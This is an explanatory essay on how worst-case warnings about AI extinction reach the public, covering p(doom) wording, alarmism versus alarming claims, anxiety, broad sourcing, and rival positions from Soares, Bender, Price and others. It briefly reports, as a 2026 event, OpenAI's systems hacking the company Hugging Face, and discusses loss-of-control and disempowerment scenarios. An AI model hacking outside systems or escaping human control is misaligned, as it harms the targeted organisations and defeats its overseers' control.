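# Worst-case messages about AI and their effect on the public: alarm, despair, misinformation and the use of many sources

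## What alarmism and broad sourcing mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control over the future. Scientists, company executives and campaigners have warned of it for years, and in 2026 their warnings reached a mass audience, largely through social media. Critics call many of these messages alarmist, saying they exaggerate the danger, spread falsehoods and drive people to despair. Those giving the warnings answer that the danger is real and that silence would be worse. Others advise the public to draw on many sources before forming a view.

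### From one sentence to a mass audience

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organizers explained in the preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to let everyone know how many experts shared that concern.

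The signed sentence ranks a priority without giving a probability, date or condition. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* made the same comparison. Both headlines claimed more than the signatories had, since a city can give floods and earthquakes equal priority while thinking floods much more likely. InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* noted that others in the field were already cautioning against alarmism.

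For three years the argument stayed mostly among people who followed AI. It reached a wider public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. A Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, described a Miami pastor being asked about AI at Bible study and a congressman being asked about it at his daughter's hockey game. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the Journal that the message "never broke containment until now". Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, a record for the page.

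*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the resignation spread fear where earlier warnings had not because people had become more receptive. It attributes this change to events during 2026, when OpenAI's systems hacked the company Hugging Face and produced a breakthrough in mathematics. The explanation is plausible, but Lambert wrote it two days after the resignation and measured nothing. This kind of spread is called amplification, in which sharing, ranking and repeated reporting bring some messages to far more people than others.

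### Existential and immediate risks

"The end of humanity" can refer to several different outcomes, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three. Extinction means that every human being has died. In an irreversible collapse, some people may survive, but they can never restore a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people live on, perhaps in material comfort, but have lost any real influence over where civilization is going and any realistic means of regaining it. All three outcomes are permanent, so a disaster that killed billions would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild and still govern themselves.

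Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against treating such possibilities as established forecasts, and they decline to give a probability. They argue that evidence for one step toward catastrophe does not automatically support the other steps. A test in which an AI system breaks into a company's network is evidence about hacking. Someone who argues that extinction could follow still has to explain why nobody could stop the damage and why no group of people anywhere would survive it.

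Immediate risks are harms that AI already causes or soon could: biased decisions, fraud, deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) and job loss. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) point out in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that these harms and existential risk do not exclude each other, although public debate often presents them as a choice. The line between the two is also blurry. In the 2023 press release, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, listed "disempowerment" among the immediate risks, alongside malicious use and misinformation.

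### What a 5 percent estimate does and does not mean

People who discuss existential risk often share their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI leading to existential catastrophe. These estimates are subjective because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains, there is no historical record of such events to calculate from and no standard method for arriving at a figure.

A hypothetical researcher, Ruth Hallam, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 5 percent. Extinction is her worst-case scenario, the most harmful outcome she considers possible. Her best guess, the outcome she thinks most likely, is the other 95 percent, in which AI does not wipe out humanity. She can still want governments to act, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire.

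Small changes in wording greatly affect how listeners understand her estimate. "AI could kill everyone this century" fits her view, but it would equally fit the view of a colleague who put the chance at one in a million. Listeners have to guess the number, and they tend to guess high. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier experiment on climate forecasts. Participants looked at a range of outcomes and chose a sea-level rise of 45 centimeters, which had a frequency of 10 percent, as one that was "possible". When asked how likely that rise was, the same people said 50 percent.

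The word "can" has a similar effect. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Participants typically wrote that the batteries "can" last 3.5 hours, the rare maximum, yet people who read statements with "can" took the outcome to be probable. Both experiments concerned quantities on a scale, whereas extinction either happens or does not, so the error may not be the same size for extinction. Still, people who hear that something "could" happen, with no probability given, probably think it more likely than the speaker meant.

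"AI will kill everyone this century" is a much cruder change. It turns 5 percent into nearly 100, and Hallam does not believe it. The word "will" also matters in reassuring reports. The Journal's account in September described the view that AI *will* cause extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts, and added that even some who think AI *could* do so consider it improbable. A reader who overlooks the verbs may wrongly conclude that hardly any expert takes the possibility seriously.

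"A 5 percent chance of extinction by 2030" keeps Hallam's number but changes the end date from 2100 to 2030. If she spread her 5 percent evenly over the years from 2027 to 2100, only about 0.3 percent would fall before the end of 2030, so the altered sentence would overstate her near-term estimate roughly eighteenfold. She might instead expect the danger to be concentrated early or late in that period, but we can't tell from her figure for the whole century.

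The conditions attached to an estimate matter as much as the dates. Suppose Hallam thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, this century. She also thinks the chance of extinction is 10 percent if that happens and zero if it doesn't. Her overall estimate of the chance of extinction is then half of 10 percent, or 5 percent. She can honestly report either figure, as long as she states the condition when she gives the 10 percent.

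Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), wanted people to abandon the term because it can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, within two centuries, or shortly after superintelligence arrives, and these probabilities may be very different. A commenter on the post imagined a conversation between Alice, whose p(doom) is 90 percent, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5 percent. Both expect humans to lose control, and neither thinks AI is likely to kill everyone. Their numbers differ because only Alice counts the loss of control as doom.

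Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, objects to p(doom) for a different reason. A single number doesn't show whether the person giving it expects governments to step in. In a thread on X that appears in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he asked for "action-conditional doom", the probability of catastrophe given that people take a particular action in response. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

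### Alarming and alarmist

An alarming message frightens people, while an alarmist message presents a danger as more likely, sooner or more certain than the cited evidence supports. Hallam, a specialist, estimates a one in twenty chance that everyone dies, which is alarming even without exaggeration. A retelling of that estimate is alarmist if it raises the probability, brings the date forward or leaves out a condition.

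All three tests can be applied to a real estimate from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 percent. According to the Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), the estimate was for the next decade and assumed no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown. Computertrends' Czech report *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026) adds that Hubinger presented the figure as a personal estimate and rated the risk from current models as low. Someone who posted "Anthropic expects today's AI to kill us all" would fail all three tests and would also present one employee's opinion as a company forecast.

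Readers can easily miss that a condition has been dropped from a claim, because the words that remain can be a genuine quotation. In remarks that appear in CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the probability of something bad is very low if developers build AI the right way and very high if they build it the wrong way. Quoting only half of that statement would understate or overstate the risk he described.

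The three tests have gaps. A video that quotes the most pessimistic of twenty researchers word for word passes all of them and still misleads viewers about the other nineteen. The tests also can't be applied to the 2023 extinction statement, because it gives no number, date or condition. Anyone who calls that statement alarmist has to argue that AI does not belong beside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk.

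Checking a retelling against Hallam's own words takes no knowledge of AI. Calling an original forecast alarmist, however, requires a view of the evidence. A colleague who puts the risk at 0.01 percent will find Hallam's estimate wildly inflated, and one who puts it at 50 percent will find her complacent. Each is judging her by their own reading of the evidence, and calling her alarmist doesn't show that the reading is right.

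Climate science faced the question of alarmism earlier. Nerlich (2013) traces talk of "alarmism" to around 1988, when climate science became climate politics. Risbey (2008), in *The new climate discourse*, tried to get past the label by reviewing the evidence for each disputed word, including "catastrophic", "rapid" and "irreversible". Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) pointed to the opposite error, arguing that a norm of restraint inclines many scientists to understate their findings. Risbey's method suits AI too, but it will settle less there because climate researchers can check a word like "rapid" against temperature records, whereas there is no record of AI catastrophes.

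### False reports and disputed forecasts

Misinformation is a false or misleading statement of fact, including a false report of what a study found or a person said. "Ruth Hallam predicts that AI will kill us by 2030" is misinformation, as anyone can confirm by looking up what she wrote. "The chance of extinction this century is 5 percent" is a forecast. Other researchers may think it far too high, and they may be right, but no one can look up the answer in 2026. Contested forecasts are therefore not misinformation, whether they are alarming or reassuring.

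Predictions are sometimes mixed with misinformation. For example, a forecaster may support a prediction with an invented experiment. The experiment is misinformation and gives the prediction no support, but the prediction may still come true.

### Worry, clinical anxiety and despair

The claim that worst-case messages harm people also conflates several things, including worry and clinical anxiety. Worry is concern about something that may happen, and it can prompt a person to act. Clinical anxiety is a condition that a professional diagnoses, typically when fear persists, is hard to control and disrupts ordinary life. Jenny Matthews, a therapist, drew roughly this distinction when she told CBS News that concern about AI is reasonable and that the question is when it starts "consuming day-to-day".

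Despair is loss of hope together with the belief that nothing one does will matter. In The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, the sociologist Sherry Turkle came close to describing it when she compared distress about AI with depression over climate change, saying that people sense something is deeply wrong and feel that action is futile. A despairing person lacks efficacy, the belief that an available action would reduce the danger and that one can take it. Of two people equally frightened by Hallam's 5 percent, one may write to a legislator while the other stops making plans.

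Popular writing tends to call all of this "AI anxiety". The phrase has no accepted definition, as the consultant Bindu Sivasankaran Nair acknowledged in a Hindustan Times opinion article. Nair cites research in which 29 percent of adults reported anxiety about AI. That figure alone does not separate people who feel uneasy now and then from those who need treatment or those who have given up.

### Many sources and independent sources

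Nair advises anxious readers to use reliable sources that help them tell fact from speculation. Broad sourcing is more specific. It means forming a view from several sources that differ in evidence, interests and outlook. For Hallam's estimate, a reader might consult her paper, a critic who thinks the risk is negligible, and someone with no product to sell or campaign to run. The reader need not give these sources equal weight. Giving two views equal space when their evidence or expert support is unequal is false balance, a mistake readers can make as easily as editors.

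The number of sources matters less than whether they are independent, meaning that their errors do not come from the same origin. Suppose a newspaper misprints Hallam's 5 percent as 50 and nine websites copy the story. A reader who checks all ten will find that they agree, but only because they all repeat the same misprint. Sources with different outlooks can also repeat the same error. If a campaigner quotes the 50 percent in horror and a columnist quotes it in mockery, both are still repeating the misprint.

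## Three positions on how the public should hear about AI catastrophe

People who agree on what Ruth Hallam's 5 percent means can still disagree about whether to tell millions of people about it. Some think worst-case messages do harm, either because frightened people behave badly or because the danger is a story that serves the AI industry. Others think the warnings are proportionate to the danger and that the public has a right to hear them. A third group wants people to hear several views and to stop treating present and future risks as competing concerns.

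### Keeping the disclosure and dropping the apocalypse

Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that AI companies should keep disclosing the risks of AI but give up the "doomerism". Abrams reasons that people who expect the world to end soon tolerate more risk and accept more extreme acts to prevent it. In Abrams's view, AI executives have done much to create that expectation and could be just as open about the risks in sober, factual language.

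To support the premise about behavior, Abrams cites violent movements that expected an apocalypse and recent attacks linked to fear of AI. These cases show that apocalyptic belief can accompany violence, but not how often it does. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they believed they were living in the end times. Almost none of the people who held that belief attacked anyone.

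Sober language is also hard to define. Abrams's examples of apocalyptic talk include Anthropic's warning about "humans losing control over AI systems" and a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". If such restrained statements count as doomerism, an executive who shares Hallam's estimate has hardly any acceptable way to disclose it, because the content itself frightens people.

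A video from November 2026 illustrates Abrams's worry better than Altman's remark does. *Do we really need to panic about AI?* (Foster, 2026) reports that the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman told viewers to panic because some of the people who foresaw AI's rapid progress expect it to kill many or all of us within five years. Bregman then advised viewers to call their representatives, protest, donate and talk to people. Foster found this ending ludicrous because calling a senator seemed absurdly small beside the end of the world. The more certain and imminent a catastrophe sounds, the less adequate ordinary politics looks, and a few listeners may conclude that more drastic action is needed.

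Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI's abilities, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI already causes harm and carries many real risks, and that a constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. He told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but he welcomed Jacob Coxon's resignation thread for revealing how people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think.

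### The extinction story as the industry's story

In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and her co-writers, Hanna and Muldowney, reject the danger itself. They call the evidence for the extinction scenarios "thin" and then "nonexistent". They argue that doomers and boosters (people who promote AI enthusiastically) are alike because both believe that AI's development is inevitable, that the result will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will turn out well if we make the right choices.

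Tenbarge (2026) writes in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* that apocalyptic announcements help companies by building market hype and influencing regulation, but terrorize the public. After she shared a skeptical thread about Coxon, anxious followers flooded her with messages. Meanwhile, people are living with pollution from data centers, fake nude images and AI disinformation.

According to this argument, there is no good evidence that AI will cause extinction, and companies profit when people believe it might. The belief also frightens the public and draws attention away from harms that are already happening. The conclusion is that journalists and politicians should treat extinction warnings as an industry narrative and spend their time on those harms.

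*Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in Nature, reached a similar conclusion without needing to show that extinction is impossible. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to develop AI, which helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. It also objected that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

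That second complaint has grown sharper since September 2026. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes Geoffrey Hinton telling the BBC's Newsnight that an extinction risk above 10 percent was "not unreasonable", to which the presenter could only answer "Wow". Bender objects that news programs treat people in the industry as the experts, whether they promise paradise or doom, and label everyone else a skeptic. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to builders who are reassuring, because knowing how to build a system doesn't by itself qualify someone to predict what it will do to a civilization.

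The image of the coin fits some people better than others. An executive who warns of extinction while building ever more powerful systems may well think that AI is inevitable and will probably turn out well. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, which would make no sense if they thought it was inevitable. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, challenges the belief that AI is inevitable without bringing up extinction. *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) describes a survey in which 70 percent of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. She urges "informed scepticism" and collective pressure on companies, and supporters of a ban on superintelligence could agree with her on that.

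Skeptics also appeal to history. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* reviews a century of predictions that technology would destroy civilization through industrial war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming, and notes that civilization has survived. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, adds the Y2K bug and recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

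That last failure is a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence. The general record is weaker evidence than it seems, because a correct prediction of human extinction would leave nobody to record it. Some of the predictions are also ambiguous. Programmers spent years repairing software before the year 2000, and some of those who feared industrial war in the 1920s correctly foresaw the bombing of cities. Palladium grants that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning, and Shariatmadari points out that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

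### Is doom talk marketing?

Many critics hold that companies warn of extinction in order to sell AI. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the strongest version of this claim because he accuses nobody of lying. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, so the investment pays off only if people adopt AI throughout their lives. They will do that only if they believe it is extraordinarily capable, and a warning that AI could end civilization encourages that belief, "intentional or not". On this argument, the warning helps to sell AI even if it is sincere and the danger is real.

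Others are less charitable. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) reads the insiders' warnings as a claim that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. To show how strange the warnings are, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport imagines in *Dear AI Companies* that Ford announces its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) had already proposed a test of industry leaders' sincerity. If they believed that existing AI or its immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centers and hand everything to governments.

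Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their book's website, in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, that executives' motives have no bearing on how a smarter-than-human machine would behave. This is logically correct, but most people can't assess the technical arguments and have to rely on what others tell them, so it matters to them whether the speaker stands to gain. For those readers, the website's other reply is stronger. Researchers with no company behind them were giving the same warning years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and people outside the industry share the concern. Lina Khan, for example, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15 percent in 2023, when she was head of the US Federal Trade Commission.

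The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, checked the claim that extinction talk serves the big technology companies against what their executives had said by late 2024. If it did, their chiefs should have been spreading it. Elon Musk was the only current leader to say explicitly that AI posed an existential risk. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Sam Altman had become quieter about the risk as OpenAI grew. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but his 2024 essay on AI's future did not mention extinction.

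A commenter on the newsletter suggested the opposite reading of Altman's history, in which he talked up the danger while OpenAI needed money and support, then dropped the subject once safety got in the way of profit. The journalist largely accepted that this might have happened, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015. Public statements alone aren't enough to tell whether Altman was cynical or changed his mind.

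By September 2026 the warnings also had an obvious downside for AI companies. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* pointed out that politicians were responding with calls for hearings and pauses, just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed fast growth before selling shares to the public. It concluded that the warnings would be a massive failure as marketing. It noted that whistleblowers can profit too, from podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups that oppose AI.

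Insincerity seems a weak explanation for the warnings in general, even if it explains a few people's. It is unclear whether the warnings help sales anyway. Serazio presents no figures on sales or investment, and the more than seventy AI commercials he studied had themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which suggests that companies prefer not to advertise danger when they pay for airtime. Even if the warnings were insincere or helped sales, the danger could still be real. The comparison with other industries gives some reason to take the warnings seriously rather than dismiss them. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* observes that the nuclear power industry always minimized its risks, and if companies normally hide dangers, an admission of danger is unusual.

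### The case for saying it plainly

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that they are describing the situation as it is. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) puts their central claim, losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, explains why they won't lead with safer-sounding subjects such as job loss or deepfakes. Their case for plain warnings has this structure:

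1. If anyone builds superintelligence under present conditions, everyone dies.
2. Companies are racing to build it and may succeed within a few years.
3. The measures that would prevent this differ from those that deal with deepfakes or bioterrorism, so governments won't stumble on them while solving other problems.
4. Governments will act only if officials and the public know what the danger is.
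5. People who believe all this should therefore say it openly, and soon.

Soares adds that people notice when someone argues for a cause he privately considers secondary, and trust him less for it. He also thinks the caution is unnecessary. At one dinner, guests who worried about AI brought up terrorists using chatbots. An elected official replied that he was much more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe humanity out, and said someone might create it within three years.

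The first step most needs defending, and nothing about communication can defend it. Anyone who gives it a probability of 5 percent, as Hallam might, will find the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* badly overstated. Yudkowsky knows how it sounds, but "someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening," he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

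ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, concentrates on what governments and the public know. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that the main obstacle to a ban is an awareness gap. ControlAI's staff have met lawmakers more than 300 times, and in most of those meetings nobody had explained extinction risk to the lawmaker before. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour blame experts who worry in private but use euphemisms in public. They cite Anthropic's head of growth, who said the company adjusts its messages to sound "softer", and their own advice is to "just tell the truth".

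They also explain why ControlAI talks only about extinction. A ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and countries that refused to join would need persuading or pressuring. They expect politicians to look for half-measures under that strain, and argue that a vague dislike of AI won't prevent this but an understanding that survival depends on the ban might. That understanding has to be spread throughout society, because officials ignore demands from one small faction.

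The 300 meetings are good evidence that many lawmakers hadn't heard the argument, although those who agree to such a meeting may be unusually receptive, and more have presumably heard it since the publicity of September 2026. The meetings are weaker evidence that lawmakers would still agree after hearing the other side. It is true and important that some leading researchers fear extinction, but politicians also need to know that others don't.

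Some who accept the danger think that bluntness is a tactical mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a split between incrementalists and Yudkowsky and Soares's institute. The incrementalists hope that moderation will keep them on good terms with academia, industry and government, while the institute thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing. Each side says what it believes, and each also thinks its own message works better as public relations.

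*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) supports the moderate position and cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. The share worried about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, while messages about existential risk increased. These figures count against the view that repetition alone raises concern, but they don't show that the messages caused the fall, since much else about AI changed in those two years.

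### The low-bar argument

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, defends warnings of AI catastrophe without predicting that it will happen. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Extinction would be about as bad as a failure can get, so we should take even a small probability of it seriously, and anyone who wants to dismiss it must show that the probability is extremely small.

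If the chance that AI kills everyone is 1 percent, the expected loss is 1 percent of about 8 billion people, or 80 million lives. This figure averages a 99 percent chance that AI kills no one with a 1 percent chance that it kills everyone, so it isn't a prediction that 80 million people will die. It lets us compare a small chance of an enormous loss with a larger chance of a smaller one. The expected loss is 400 million lives at Hallam's estimate of 5 percent, and still 800,000 at her skeptical colleague's estimate of 0.01 percent.

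Price compares the risk of AI catastrophe with the risks of spaceflight and commercial aviation. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the booster seals fail. NASA's management aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill the whole species. A 1 percent risk would be 100,000 times that limit. The comparison treats the creation of powerful AI as a single flight with all of humanity on board.

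The rule also determines who has the burden of proof. A criminal court would rather free some guilty people than convict an innocent one, so the prosecution must prove guilt. An emergency room does the reverse, admitting many patients with harmless chest pain to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack. Price thinks extinction risk should be treated like chest pain in an emergency room. He criticizes Nature's editors for dismissing the concern as "fearmongering" when some of the field's leading scientists share it and the editors had no comparable expertise on the other side.

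One objection is that this reasoning justifies alarm about anything. Someone might assert that a new phone app has a one in a billion chance of ending humanity. The expected loss is eight lives, which sounds like enough to ban the app. He can raise the figure by counting future generations, since a one in a trillion chance of losing a quadrillion future people comes to a thousand lives. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, because the "mugger" can win any argument by naming a bigger catastrophe. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the AI entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan made much the same point. He put extinction by AI in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow, which he can't rule out but nobody runs around worrying about.

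Price concedes that the objection is reasonable and gives two replies. First, any practical use of the rule has to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm, which rules out the man with the phone app. Second, the probabilities AI researchers give are "very far from tiny", and Pascal's mugging is a problem when the chance is one in a trillion rather than one in a hundred.

The reply works only if the researchers' probabilities mean something, and several critics say they don't. Big Technology calls them guesswork with a percentage attached. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares them to late-night talk in a dormitory. Price answers that risk managers often have to work with imprecise, contested judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. The space shuttle supports Price's point. Its managers' and engineers' estimates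 of the risk differed a thousandfold, and the program eventually lost two of its 135 missions, close to what the engineers had estimated. But the engineers had designed the parts they were worried about and could study hardware and test flights, whereas nobody has yet built the superintelligence whose risks AI researchers are estimating.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that scientists, editors and governments should investigate the risk. Some of its users want it to support more, but it does not show that extinction is likely or that frightening millions of people is a good way to get the risk investigated. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who read Soares's book in advance, took roughly the position the argument supports. He doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, but allowed that he might lack imagination and favored prudent steps against the worst case.

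### Hearing several views

The case for listening widely has to be pieced together, because no single author sets out all of it. Present and future risks can both be real. Outsiders can't yet settle how likely a catastrophe is, and every camp includes people with something to gain. Someone who listens to only one camp won't hear what it leaves out. The public should therefore hear several views, and judge the arguments more than the people making them.

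Fabrizio Gilardi and Emma Hoes ran experiments on whether extinction headlines distract readers from present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said of AI's risks that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers, made a similar plea in 2023, arguing in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction. Price agrees that a regulator has to deal with both kinds of risk, partly because decisions made about technology now can limit the choices available later.

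*Hank Green on AI's Real Danger, Who Controls How We See Reality* summarizes the AI risks listed by Hank Green, who makes educational videos for a large online audience. They range from present troubles, such as biased algorithms and energy use, through an economic bubble and concentrated power, to mass unemployment, autonomous warfare and superintelligence. Green thinks the greatest danger is that a few companies' recommendation systems and chatbots will quietly define reality for everyone else. He has also recommended ControlAI to his viewers, in a video that ControlAI financed, according to fromjason.xyz.

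The journalist Jesse Singal discusses how to judge arguments about AI in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. He says he is "pretty worried" but can't be more precise. He objects to people who dismiss warnings because those who give them often belong to odd subcultures. He also objects to people who trust Nvidia's Huang because he sounds calm, since few people would lose more from a panic about AI than Huang. Singal discloses that he donates to effective altruism, a charity movement with close ties to the people who worry about extinction.

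Coxon's case shows how unreliable such shortcuts are. Tenbarge introduced him as having reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Marcus, who thinks the 2030 forecast is wrong, pointed out that Coxon had also spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Neither fact shows whether the forecast is right, but a reader who knew only about his time at Anthropic would have underestimated his experience.

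Both other camps can object to this advice. Bender and colleagues hold that there is no evidence for extinction, so giving it an equal hearing would be false balance. Soares holds that extinction is the default outcome, in which case listing it beside energy use and biased algorithms hides the one item that matters. Each objection is sound if its author is right about the evidence, but an undecided listener doesn't yet know who is right. Bender and colleagues offer anxious readers a long list of books, articles and films, but these are by critics of the AI industry and the ideas behind it, so someone could work through the whole list without meeting the best case for the other side.

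### The facts in dispute

This disagreement is partly about values. Soares thinks people who expect extinction should say so even if it frightens others, and no survey could prove him wrong. Much of the rest depends on facts that researchers can study.

The most important question is how likely catastrophe is, and whether expert estimates are any guide to that. Price's reply to the mugging objection fails if Kaplan is right to group AI catastrophe with alien landings. But if a few percent is a reasonable estimate, it is reckless to dismiss the subject as a sales pitch.

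The camps also assume different things about what reaches the public. Soares and ControlAI picture a lawmaker hearing an honest explanation for the first time. Abrams and Tenbarge picture people getting the message from a film trailer or a viral post. Both happen, but the case for speaking plainly is much weaker if people typically get the message from a trailer or post that omits the dates and conditions.

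The three positions also depend on different claims about how the messages affect people. Nature's argument holds only if extinction talk crowds out concern about present harms. Abrams's holds only if such talk makes some people more willing to accept extreme acts. ControlAI's position depends on the talk producing informed pressure for a ban, and would be undermined if it mostly produced resignation.

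Advice to hear many views assumes that people who consult several sources end up closer to the truth than people who rely on one. That assumption could easily be wrong if the sources aren't independent. Even if they are, listeners who can't tell a strong argument from a weak one may become more confused, or pick the view they already found most comfortable.

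## How likely experts think catastrophe is, and how far they disagree

Most people can't estimate the danger of AI themselves, so they tend to judge whether a warning is out of proportion by comparing it with what experts believe. But experts disagree widely. In 2026, the middle estimate on one panel of AI experts was a 5 percent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity this century. A few months later, a safety researcher at OpenAI put the chance of human extinction within three years at 70 percent if nobody intervenes.

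### The latest panel

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict events. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually accurate prediction records) and members of the public. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of people alive (over 800 million at today's population) die within five years.

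The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares a slow scenario, in which AI is still a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, with a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' estimates with no scenario specified, along with forecasts that four leading AI models made in September. All figures are medians, so half the answers were higher and half were lower.

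| Chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no scenario specified | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before a catastrophe.

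The AI models' forecasts deserve some attention because a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test in July 2026. But the four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, and the models were presumably exposed to many human estimates, so their forecasts are hardly independent of those estimates.

The experts thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while the public's median was 35 percent. On other questions, the public is more worried. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 possible developments, and the experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did.

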